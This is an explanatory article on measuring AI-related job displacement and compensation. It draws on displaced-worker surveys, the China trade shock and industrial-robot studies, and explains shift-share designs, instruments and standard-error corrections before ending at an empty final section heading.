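# Measuring and Compensating Job Losses from AI: Lessons from Trade Shocks

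## Job loss, exposure and compensation: the basic ideas

Job displacement is the lasting loss of a worker's existing job for reasons other than the worker's conduct, such as a plant closing or an employer abolishing the position. The US government has surveyed displaced workers every two years since 1984. Much of the research on the causes of displacement concerns international trade, because imports hurt some industries and towns badly and barely affected others. Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, has now raised a similar worry about office work. Economists are therefore returning to the trade research for ways to count lost jobs and for evidence on efforts to help the people who lost them.

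### Displacement, turnover and slower hiring

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency for labour-market data, treats people aged 20 and over as displaced if they lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. Its main figures cover only those who had held the job for at least three years. According to the bureau's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million such workers lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, 746,000 more than in the 2021–23 survey period. Another 4.1 million displaced workers had held their jobs for less than three years. Among the long-tenured workers, 44 per cent lost their jobs because the employer abolished their position or shift. Workers replaced by software would often fall into that category, but so would those who lost jobs in an ordinary reorganisation,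 and the survey's list of reasons does not separate the two groups.

Displacement makes up a small part of the movement in and out of jobs. US employers recorded about 5.3 million separations in June 2026, 3.2 million of them quits, according to the government's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026). Many layoffs also do little lasting harm. To isolate the serious cases, Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, counted only men who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and who left while its workforce was shrinking by 30 per cent or more and did not quickly recover. By this measure, the yearly displacement rate was 1.9 per cent in 1980 and 5.0 per cent in 1983, after a deep recession.

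A firm can also shrink without displacing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people quit. This hurts applicants who would otherwise have been hired, many of them young, but counts of displaced workers don't include them. Displacement excludes changes in the work a job involves, too. An accountant who hands data entry to software and spends the time with clients has the same job in the official records, though the work is different and the pay may change. The distinction matters for compensation because a benefit for people who lost a job would not help a graduate who was never hired.

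### How long the losses last

Displaced workers' earnings fall sharply and then recover only in part. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25 per cent a year. Davis and von Wachter followed men aged 50 or under through Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. In the first year, men displaced in recessions earned 39 per cent less than before, measured against similar men who kept their jobs, and men displaced in better times earned 25 per cent less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15 to 20 per cent for men displaced in recessions and about 10 per cent for the others. This is a demanding benchmark, because the comparison group included only men who stayed with their employer in the displacement year and the next two years, and working lives are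 often less steady than that.

Displaced workers lose more earnings from taking a worse-paid job afterwards than from being unemployed, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a later article by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan. They give two main reasons for the lower pay. Experience with one employer's processes and products is worth less to the next employer, and companies that promote from within make outsiders start again near the bottom. Unemployment insurance (UI), the general US benefit for people laid off, offsets about half of the lost earnings for roughly six months but does not make up for lower pay in the next job.

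Losses vary widely around the average, however. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied every firm closure in West Germany from 2000 to 2005. The most common loss over five years was only three months' pay, and about a quarter of the workers gained. A minority with catastrophic losses raised the average loss. Workers from the same firm, in the same role and of similar age and education, fared very differently, so a government would struggle to identify in advance who will need the most help.

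### Why AI can cut, change or raise employment

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, begin with how firms divide tasks between labour and capital, meaning machines and software. Automation moves a task from labour to capital, and they call the resulting fall in demand for labour the "displacement effect". The term refers to tasks, so a worker can feel the effect and still keep the job. New tasks for people raise demand for labour. In the model that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) applies to AI, a firm must complete every task to have anything to sell, and it shifts more tasks to AI as AI improves or becomes cheaper.

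Take an insurance clerk who reads claims, checks them against policies and telephones customers. AI might take over the reading, speed up the checking and leave the telephone calls alone. Whether the insurer then needs fewer clerks depends partly on how much more business the cheaper service brings in. Some simple algebra shows the role of demand. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *a* times as much as before and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Sales then grow by a factor of *a*^*e*, while each worker covers *a* times as much, so

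employment after ÷ employment before = *a*^(*e* − 1)

If output per worker rises by a quarter, *a* is 1.25. That is a plausible figure, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. With this gain, employment falls by 11 per cent if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 25 per cent if *e* is 2. Real firms have costs besides labour and may keep part of the saving as profit, so prices fall less and demand grows less than in this example.

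Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* shows that textiles, steel and car making all added workers for decades while their productivity climbed rapidly. The effect on an occupation also depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, which uses data from 2010 to 2023, found that demand fell for the tasks AI could do. Where AI could do only a few of an occupation's tasks, however, workers shifted their effort to the others and the occupation lost less. The overall effect on employment was modest. Nearly all of those years came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the finding mostly concerns older kinds of AI.

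### Comparing the more and the less exposed

Nobody can observe the labour market that would have existed without AI, so researchers compare groups that differ in exposure. Exposure is how strongly a place, industry or occupation could be affected by a change such as new imports or new software, and it does not by itself imply harm. The difference in outcomes between more and less exposed groups is a relative effect. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The relative change is close to zero and, if anything, unemployment rose less among the most exposed workers.

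A relative effect can understate or overstate total job losses. If AI made employers everywhere more cautious about hiring, unemployment could rise equally in more and less exposed occupations, and comparing them would show no effect. If instead 100 people lost jobs in exposed occupations and all found work in less exposed ones, employment would fall by 100 in the first group and rise by 100 in the second. The comparison would show a gap of 200 jobs, although total employment had not changed.

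The groups may also have been diverging already, a pattern economists call a pre-trend. According to two studies that SIEPR cites, hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared. A Brookings Institution analysis lists other ways in which exposed occupations may differ from the rest, including over-hiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work. On its own, falling employment in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the decline. Goldschlag makes a similar point about public statistics generally in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*.

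One remedy is an instrument, something that affects who is exposed but has no other connection with the outcome. Companies that adopt AI early may be growing quickly anyway, so a plain comparison would credit AI with growth that had other causes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* uses firms' historical hiring links with particular universities as an instrument. The idea is that old recruiting habits affect how easily a firm can take up AI without otherwise changing its need for staff today. Researchers have to argue that an instrument has no other connection with the outcome, because data can rarely settle the question.

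Every estimate also carries chance error, and a confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Davis and von Wachter estimated that each extra percentage point on the unemployment rate in the year of displacement deepens the third-year earnings loss by 2.2 per cent of previous earnings. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, was 0.8 points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 0.6 to 3.8 and excludes zero. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval would have run from about −1.7 to 6.1, and the same estimate would have been a null result, meaning that researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The data would still have been compatible with an effect nearly three times as large as the estimate.

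Selection bias, mainly a problem when judging programmes, arises when the people who enter a programme differ from those who stay out in ways that affect the outcome. In their article on retraining, Jacobson and colleagues imagine a course that costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year. With future income discounted at 2 per cent a year, the course is worth a net $40,000 to a 30-year-old with 35 working years left and $15,700 to a 50-year-old with 15. The older worker would need a raise of about $3,900 a year to get the same net benefit. Older people who enrol will therefore tend to be those who expect unusually large gains. An evaluator who looked only at participants might wrongly conclude that older workers in general learn more.

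### Winners, losers and compensation

New technology and freer trade both tend to make a country richer while leaving some of its people poorer. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed judging such changes by whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, which made food cheaper at the expense of landowners. Kaldor considered whether the losers should actually be compensated a political question outside economists' competence, so a change can pass his test even if no loser receives anything.

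Making up lost earnings is expensive when the losses last for decades. Jacobson and colleagues consider a worker whose pay drops from $30,000 to $25,000 a year. If retraining earns the same 7 per cent return as ordinary schooling, closing the gap takes an investment of just over $70,000, including the wages the worker gives up while studying. Typical public programmes invested about a tenth of that. The economists also question whether help should depend on the cause of the loss. In Washington State, long-serving workers displaced from jobs outside manufacturing were still earning about 20 per cent less four years later. The economists concluded that fairness probably cannot justify programmes for particular manufacturing industries. They counted Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US scheme of income support and training for workers who lost jobs because of trade, as one such programme.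 A fund reserved for people displaced by AI would face the same objection.

### Why trade is the usual comparison

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Americans got cheaper goods, but many factory workers lost their jobs. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson named this the China shock. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, reports two opposing views on whether AI resembles it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is following the same course and expects it to create more jobs than it destroys. Autor rejects the comparison because imports hit particular industries and regions and were a pure loss for the firms there, whereas AI affects job functions across the economy and many firms will welcome it as a rise in productivity. He still expects AI to displace workers.

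Autor's objection applies to methods as well as outcomes. Comparing regions worked for studying trade because some had far more import-competing factories than others. Brookings notes that office and clerical work, much of it highly exposed to AI, is not especially concentrated in particular places. That may make it easier for a displaced clerk to find another job nearby, but it also gives researchers smaller differences between regions to study. It is therefore an open question whether the methods economists developed for trade can track job losses from AI as they happen. The other question is whether TAA helped displaced workers enough to be worth copying.

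The United States shows no economy-wide wave of AI job loss in late 2026. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). Unemployment dipped to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds weaker employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them.

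## The China shock study: counting jobs lost to imports

Around 2000, most economists believed that trade had done little to shrink American manufacturing, and that anyone who lost a job to imports could easily move to another region. *Trade and labor markets* (Autor, IZA World of Labor) describes how China's rise overturned that consensus. US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in constant dollars. Over the same years, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell by a third. These national trends alone are weak evidence that imports caused the decline, because recessions and automation also eliminate factory jobs, so *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared local areas within the US.

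### Measuring each place's exposure

The economists divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties with strong commuting ties inside the group and weak ties outside it. Each zone stands in for a local labour market. Counting the goods that physically arrive in a zone would be no use, since a Chinese sofa sold in Texas competes with a furniture factory in North Carolina. So the economists took the national growth in imports of each product and shared it out according to where the Americans who made that product worked:

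ΔIPWᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lᵢ)

Here *i* is a commuting zone and *j* is an industry. Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in the zone who worked in the industry at the start of the period, and Lⱼ is the number who worked in it nationwide, so the first fraction is the zone's share of the industry's national employment. ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports of that industry's products from China. Lᵢ is the zone's total employment, and dividing by it makes large cities and small towns comparable. Σⱼ adds the results over 397 manufacturing industries. The total, ΔIPWᵢ, is the growth in Chinese imports per worker in the zone.

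Swapping the two denominators leaves the answer unchanged and makes the logic easier to see:

ΔIPWᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lᵢ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lⱼ)

The first fraction is now the share of local workers in the industry, and the second is the growth in imports per American worker in that industry. Economists call this a shift-share design because it weights national changes (the shifts) by each region's mix of industries (the shares).

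If furniture imports rise by $10,000 for every American furniture worker, a town where 20 per cent of workers make furniture has an exposure to these imports of 0.20 × $10,000, or $2,000 per worker. In a town where 2 per cent of workers make furniture, the exposure is $200 per worker.

Real zones differed by about as much. Among the 40 largest, exposure between 2000 and 2007 grew at a ten-year rate of $7,320 per worker in San Jose and $590 in Orlando. The share of manufacturing in a zone explained less than a quarter of this variation. Which goods its factories made mattered more. By 2007 China supplied over 40 per cent of US imports of luggage, toys, and rubber and plastic footwear. The economists therefore held the initial manufacturing share constant in their main estimates, which in effect compares zones with similar amounts of manufacturing but different products.

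### Why the study needed an instrument

Imports from China can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with China. If Americans start buying more furniture in general, both imports from China and the sales of American factories rise. A furniture town's exposure to imports then goes up just as its factories are hiring, so a simple comparison of towns makes imports look less harmful than they are.

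Autor and colleagues wanted to isolate the import growth that came from China becoming a better and cheaper producer. As an instrument, they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. A boom in American demand should not by itself make Germans or Australians buy more Chinese furniture, so growth common to all these markets probably reflects changes in China. The economists recalculated each zone's exposure using these exports in place of US imports. They also used each zone's employment mix from ten years earlier, in case firms had already cut jobs in anticipation of Chinese competition. They then predicted each zone's actual exposure from the recalculated measure and related changes in manufacturing employment to the predicted exposure.

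Using the instrument more than tripled the estimate. Each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker was associated with a fall of 0.60 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, compared with 0.17 points without the instrument. Errors in measuring local employment account for about a quarter of the difference, and the economists attribute the rest to demand.

An instrument of this kind fails if something other than China's rise pushed up imports in all the rich countries together. Housing booms in many of them in the 2000s, for example, could have raised demand for imported building materials. When the economists dropped steel, flat glass and cement, the estimate barely moved. Dropping computers made it larger, and dropping clothing, footwear and textiles cut it to 0.51. Another objection is harder to answer: automation may have weakened the same labour-intensive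 industries across the rich world, and so increased imports from China. The economists conceded that they could not rule this out, but argued that it was unlikely to be the main reason imports grew, since productivity in Chinese manufacturing rose by 8.0 per cent a year from 1998 to 2007, against 3.9 per cent in the United States.

They also checked whether the zones that Chinese imports would hit after 1990 were already losing factory jobs. In the 1970s those zones did better than others. In the 1980s they did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

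### Jobs, wages and migration

The main estimate covers two periods, 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007. Each additional $1,000 of import exposure per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.596 percentage points. The standard error was 0.099, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 points.

With this coefficient, the share of working-age residents in manufacturing jobs falls by 1.19 percentage points in the furniture town with $2,000 of exposure and by 0.12 points in the one with $200. If each town has 50,000 working-age residents, that is a loss of about 596 manufacturing jobs in the first and 60 in the second.

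The lost factory jobs were not replaced by other jobs in the same zone. Total employment fell by 0.77 points of the working-age population for each $1,000, slightly more than manufacturing employment did. Unemployment accounted for only 0.22 points of that fall. The other 0.55 points were people who had left the labour force, so the unemployment figures missed nearly three-quarters of the fall in employment. Employment fell by 1.11 points among adults without any college education and by 0.42 points among those with some.

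Average weekly earnings fell by about 0.76 per cent for each $1,000 of exposure. The fall was entirely outside manufacturing, where former factory workers were now competing for jobs and local customers had less to spend. Average pay inside manufacturing did not detectably change. One explanation is that the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first, which raises the average among those who remain.

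Economists had expected people to move away from areas that lost jobs to imports. With full controls, the estimated effect on a zone's working-age population was close to zero, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of about 1.5 per cent to a rise of about 1.4 per cent. That estimate alone is weak evidence that people stayed, but local unemployment and non-participation also rose by enough to account for essentially all the lost factory jobs.

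### Persistence: places recovered before people did

The 2013 paper's data ended while imports were still surging, so they could not show whether the job losses were permanent or the recovery was only slow. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the data to 2019. By then, China's share of US manufacturing imports had levelled off; it was 23.4 per cent in 2010 and 23.6 per cent in 2018. The new paper measured exposure by import penetration, the growth in Chinese imports as a share of everything Americans bought from an industry, again weighted by local employment.

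The losses kept growing after the shock stopped. For each percentage point of exposure, manufacturing employment as a share of the working-age population was down by 1.45 points in 2007, 1.90 points in 2015 and 1.79 points in 2019. Total employment was still down by 1.74 points in 2019. Migration did little to help, since the population fell detectably only among people aged 25 to 39 and the foreign-born.

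The effects differed between places with few graduates and places with many. Hickory and Raleigh, in North Carolina, were both among the 5 per cent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 per cent of Hickory's working-age residents had a manufacturing job and 16 per cent had a degree. In Raleigh the figures were 17 and 34 per cent. Zones with relatively few graduates, like Hickory, lost jobs both in manufacturing and in other sectors, and their residents stayed. In zones with more graduates, the overall employment rate eventually rose, though more because people left than because new jobs appeared.

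In *Comments and Discussion*, published alongside the 2021 paper, the economist Marianne Bertrand doubted that the persistence was all due to one past shock. Imports from Vietnam and its neighbours kept growing after 2010 and may have hurt the same towns. The Great Recession also struck while many displaced workers were looking for jobs, and the zones most exposed to China tended to be more exposed to the recession too. The point about Vietnam is probably minor, since low-wage Southeast Asian countries' share of US manufacturing imports rose by only 1.2 percentage points between 2010 and 2018. The recession matters more, because losing a job in a slump does more lasting harm than losing one in good times. Some of the persistence may therefore be due to the recession's timing.

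All of these estimates describe places, whose residents change over time. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records that follow individual workers. They found that the number of jobs in the exposed zones recovered after 2010, but the new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and immigrants starting their first US jobs, and few former factory workers moved into them. A summary by three of the five economists, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), adds that the growth was mostly in low-paid work in shops, health care, schools and restaurants. By 2013 this growth had offset the number of factory jobs lost. Employment per resident stayed depressed because the population grew faster than the number of jobs, so the 2021 paper, which used employment rates, found no recovery.

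Most of the workers who were there in 2000 stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly, and they became less likely to leave the area than similar workers elsewhere. Those who had started in the top third of earners had caught up with their peers by 2019, while employment fell sharply among those who had started in the bottom third.

According to the same records, a drop in young people entering manufacturing accounts for 56 per cent of the sector's contraction in exposed zones between 2000 and 2019. On this accounting, most of the "jobs lost to imports" reflect a shortage of openings for newcomers, and displacement of existing workers explains less than half.

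### The missing intercept

A comparison of zones yields only a relative effect. The reason lies in the equation that the economists estimated, which in simplified form is:

change in zone *i* = γ + β × exposureᵢ + errorᵢ

β is the coefficient of −0.596. γ, the intercept, is the change common to all zones in the period. Anything that trade with China did to every zone equally goes into γ, along with national recessions, interest rates and everything else that happened to the whole country. The regression produces a value for γ, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to China. Economists call trade's share of it the missing intercept.

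Comparing zones gives the same coefficient whether trade with China also raised or lowered manufacturing employment by the same amount everywhere. Suppose cheaper Chinese goods left households everywhere with more to spend, and this raised manufacturing employment by 0.5 points in every zone. The first furniture town then loses 0.69 points and the second gains 0.38. If trade with China instead lowered employment by 0.5 points in every zone, the towns lose 1.69 and 0.62 points. The gap is 1.07 points in both cases.

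The national effects could plausibly be positive or negative. Cheaper parts help American manufacturers and exports to China support jobs, but laid-off workers buy less from the rest of the country. Autor and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that they could not rule out national effects on employment and wages. In 2021 they tested for one kind of spillover, whether a zone suffered when large or nearby zones were hit, and found only small and imprecise effects. That test cannot detect an effect that reaches every zone equally.

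Estimating the intercept requires a model of the whole economy or separate evidence on prices. The 2021 paper uses both to estimate the effect on income. Two models imply that the China shock raised average national income by about 0.2 per cent. If that is right, 223 zones with about a third of the population ended up worse off. Price data suggest a gain of about 1.25 per cent, in which case 82 zones with 6.3 per cent of the population would have had a net loss.

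### How many jobs in total?

Any national count of lost jobs depends on an assumption about the intercept. In 2013 Autor and colleagues assumed that the effect they estimated by comparing zones also applied to the country as a whole. They defended this by arguing that US imports from China had grown far more than US exports to China, so exports would offset few of the losses. Average exposure rose by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007. At 0.596 percentage points per $1,000, that implies a fall of 1.10 points in manufacturing employment. The actual fall was 2.00 points, so imports would explain 55 per cent of the decline. The same calculation for 1990 to 2007 gives 44 per cent.

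The economists then cut these figures roughly in half. The coefficient measures the harm from imports that grew because China became more competitive, but total import growth also includes goods that Americans wanted more of, which may do less damage. They estimated that 48 per cent of the variation in exposure came from the supply side. Counting only that part lowers the share of the decline explained to 26 per cent for 2000–07 and 21 per cent for the whole period, or about 1.5 million jobs. The well-known claim that China caused a quarter of the decline comes from these estimates.

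The 2021 paper attributes 59 per cent of the fall in manufacturing's employment share between 2001 and 2019 to import competition, or 51 per cent in census data. Unlike the 2013 paper, it does not reduce its estimate to exclude demand-driven imports. The 59 per cent should therefore be compared with the 2013 paper's unreduced figure of 55 per cent, and most of the apparent jump from a quarter comes from the difference in method. Applying the 2013 reduction to the later figure would give roughly 28 per cent, although this comparison is loose because the two papers measure exposure differently. Which version is better depends on whether demand-driven imports hurt factories as much as other imports do, and neither paper establishes this.

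IZA World of Labor reports a 2016 study by Acemoglu, Autor and three co-authors that compared industries rather than regions. It attributes 560,000 lost manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011 to direct competition from China, a tenth of the total decline. Including job losses at those industries' suppliers raises the estimate to 2.0 million jobs across the economy, and allowing for local spending and for workers finding other jobs raises it to 2.4 million.

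Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) objected that all these counts leave out exports, and extended the industry method to cover American imports from and exports to the whole world. They found that the United States lost 533,000 jobs to import competition from 1999 to 2011 and gained 411,000 from exports. Over the longer period from 1991 to 2011, they found a net gain of 379,000 jobs. These figures appear in National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024), an op-ed that argues against judging trade by jobs at all.

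Autor and colleagues reply that the offset comes from exports to the rest of the world, many of which might have happened without China's rise, rather than from trade with China. Between 2000 and 2012, US manufacturing imports from China rose by $292 billion and exports to China by $71 billion, and Feenstra, Ma and Xu themselves detected no effect of exports to China on manufacturing employment. When the 2013 paper subtracted exports to China from the exposure measure, the coefficient shrank from 0.60 to 0.45 but remained clearly different from zero.

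Bertrand doubts that the smaller flow can be ignored, since "a quarter of a massive number is still a massive number". She also points to cheap Chinese parts, which one study found had created more American jobs than import competition destroyed. And she thinks the timing fits badly, because Chinese imports rose smoothly through the 2000s, while factory jobs disappeared mainly in two recessions and held fairly steady between 2003 and the second. The reply in the 2021 paper is that automation does not fit the pattern either, since productivity growth slowed after 2004 and the zones most exposed to automation were mostly not the ones most exposed to China.

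The researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Feenstra, Ma and Xu ask how trade as a whole affected employment, so exports plainly count. Autor and his co-authors ask how China's surge affected it, and the evidence that job gains fully offset the losses is weaker, though the role of cheap parts remains unsettled. The local estimates hold either way, because few furniture workers moved to the zones where export jobs were created.

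### Ten years from shock to estimate

Autor, Dorn and Hanson released *The China Syndrome* as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in May 2012, more than ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization and about two years after the shock peaked. Bernard, Jensen and Schott had already shown in 2006 that US plants facing more competition from low-wage countries were more likely to close, but their data ended in 1997.

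Part of the delay came from the data. The 2013 paper used the 1990 and 2000 censuses and household surveys pooled over 2006 to 2008, so it could compare each zone at only a few points in time. Evidence on how long the losses lasted did not appear until 2021, and records showing that newcomers rather than displaced workers had filled the new jobs not until 2025. With the same ten-year lag, counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the first comparable estimate for generative AI would come in about 2033.

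## Robots and regional AI exposure: the trade method applied to technology

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied the trade method to industrial robots, which are machines that run automatically and that a firm can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Lifts and textile looms don't count, because each has a single purpose. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, adding about one robot per thousand workers in the United States. Car makers had 38 per cent of all robots.

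### From robots per industry to robots per town

Nobody had counted the robots in each commuting zone. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore started from counts by industry and shared them out according to where each industry's workers lived, as the import study had done with Chinese goods. They first subtracted the robots that an industry bought only because it was growing:

penetrationⱼ = (ΔRⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) − gⱼ × (Rⱼ ÷ Lⱼ)

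Rⱼ is the number of robots in industry *j* at the start of the period, ΔRⱼ is the increase, Lⱼ is the industry's workforce in thousands in 1990, and gⱼ is the growth of its output. If an industry goes from 2 to 10 robots per thousand workers while its output grows by half, its penetration is 8 − 0.5 × 2, or 7. A zone's exposure is then the average penetration of its industries, weighted by local employment:

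exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lᵢ) × penetrationⱼ

A town with 20 per cent of its workers in that industry, and the rest in industries without robots, has an exposure of 0.20 × 7, or 1.4 robots per thousand workers. The formula has the same structure as the one for imports, but the robot data cover only 19 industries, compared with 397 in the import study.

American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly. Car makers might automate because their unions push up wages, and a recession in Detroit would change both local employment and local investment. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as an instrument. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their purchases should reflect advances in the technology rather than problems in American industry. They left out Germany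 because it was too far ahead to be a good guide. They also used each zone's industry mix from 1970, before robots could have altered it.

The comparison would still be biased if another shock hit the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Chinese imports, the most obvious candidate, do not seem to be the problem, because the manufacturing industries that added the most robots tended to face less Chinese competition, with a correlation of −0.39. There was also no detectable pre-trend, as employment between 1970 and 1990 moved almost identically in the zones that robots would later affect most and in other zones.

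### What happened to jobs and wages

Each extra robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other zones. The standard errors were 0.09 and 0.15, so both effects are clearly different from zero. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand residents, and 0.39 points is 3.9 jobs per thousand residents, so each robot reduced a zone's employment by roughly six jobs.

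The job loss per robot is larger than the number of workers a robot could replace directly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo assume is about three. Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the lost employment. Most of the rest was in industries such as construction, retail and personal services, which lost customers as factory pay fell. About three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, much as in the zones hit by Chinese imports.

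Comparing zones again gives only a relative effect, which leaves out the gains from cheaper goods in other zones and higher incomes for shareholders across the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these gains with a model of trade between zones, in which robots cut costs by about 30 per cent. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42 per cent, about half the local effect. They advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones because the national figures depend on the model. They also estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment about 2.5 times as much as robots did.

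When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the employment effect shrank by about 40 per cent and the wage effect grew by about 40 per cent. They suggest some jobs may have returned as pay fell in the affected zones.

In 2018, Graetz and Michaels used the same robot counts to compare industries across countries and reached the more favourable conclusion that robots raised productivity and wages, though they reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. The productivity results of the two studies are consistent, since output in the American industries that adopted robots also grew as their workforces shrank, but the wage results differ, possibly because the studies measure different people's pay. Workers who remain in a more productive industry can earn more while wages fall at nearby shops and building firms, and a study would detect that fall only if it compared places.

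### Two ways for the method to be valid

A shift-share estimate combines local shares with national shifts, and either can justify a causal interpretation. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel 2024; published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2025) explains when each justification works.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift set out the argument from shares in 2020. It holds if places with large and small shares of an industry would have followed the same path without the change under study. In 1980, for example, a sudden wave of Cuban migrants arrived in the United States. A city's earlier share of Cubans is a plausible instrument for the number of migrants it received, because that share has little to do with anything else that might change local wages.

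The share of local workers who make cars or furniture measures a town's exposure to imports, robots, fuel prices and anything else that affects those industries. Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "generic" and point out that the robot and import studies use essentially the same shares as instruments for different things. Neither study can therefore rely on the argument from shares.

The robot study is particularly open to this objection. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors devised weights that show how much an estimate depends on each industry's share, and in the robot study the car industry has a weight of 50 to 90 per cent. Anything else that happened to car-making towns between 1990 and 2007 could therefore distort the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo responded by estimating the effect separately for robots in car making and robots elsewhere. The coefficients were −0.46 and −0.37,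 a difference that could be due to chance. This is reassuring, although the estimate for the other industries is less precise.

The argument from shifts requires no assumption about the shares. If a government gives each industry a subsidy by lottery, the average subsidy across a town's industries is a matter of luck, even though towns differ in many ways. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) showed that a regional shift-share regression gives the same coefficient as a regression across industries that uses the shifts directly. The method therefore needs many shifts that are as good as random, and adding more towns cannot make up for having too few shifts.

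A handful of large industries can dominate even a long list, so the guide recommends reporting the effective number of shifts:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σₖ sₖ²

Here sₖ is industry *k*'s average share of employment across places. With four industries at 25 per cent each, the sum of squares is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and the effective number is four. If one industry has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52, and the effective number is 1.9. The researcher then learns about as much from the four industries as from two of equal size. Where several shifts tend to move together, the guide suggests counting them as one cluster, which lowers the number further.

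The shares should also add up to one. In the import study they did not, because only manufacturing faced Chinese competition. A town with more manufacturing would therefore have had higher measured exposure even if the import shifts had been random, and manufacturing was declining for other reasons. Researchers can correct for this by controlling for the total manufacturing share, measured at the same date as the other shares, and letting its effect differ by decade. When Borusyak and colleagues did this with the import data, the estimated job losses were smaller, especially for total employment.

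### Why the usual error margins are too narrow

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, tested the usual standard error formulas on shocks that could not have had any effect. They kept the real industry mix of 722 commuting zones and the real changes in employment from 2000 to 2007, but replaced the national shock to each of 396 manufacturing industries with a random number. They did this 30,000 times. A sound test should find a statistically significant effect in about 5 per cent of such samples. For the employment rate, the two usual formulas gave significant effects in 38 per cent and 49 per cent of samples. For manufacturing employment, one of them did so in more than half of the samples.

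Towns with similar industries are hit by similar shocks. If a housing slump hurts furniture makers, furniture towns hundreds of miles apart all suffer. The usual formulas treat these towns as independent evidence, or at most group them by state, even though they partly repeat the same evidence. This makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Adão and colleagues' correction, which in effect groups towns by industry, widened the intervals in the import study by 23 to 66 per cent. At the upper end of that range, the interval for manufacturing jobs per $1,000 of imports would widen from 0.4–0.8 points to roughly 0.3–0.9. The effects remained statistically significant.

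Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with a similar correction and found no systematic difference. This provides limited reassurance, because Adão and colleagues found that even their corrected formulas report too many false effects when there are few industries or when one is much larger than the rest. The robot study has both problems, with only 19 industries and car making dominant among them.

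### Why AI fails both tests

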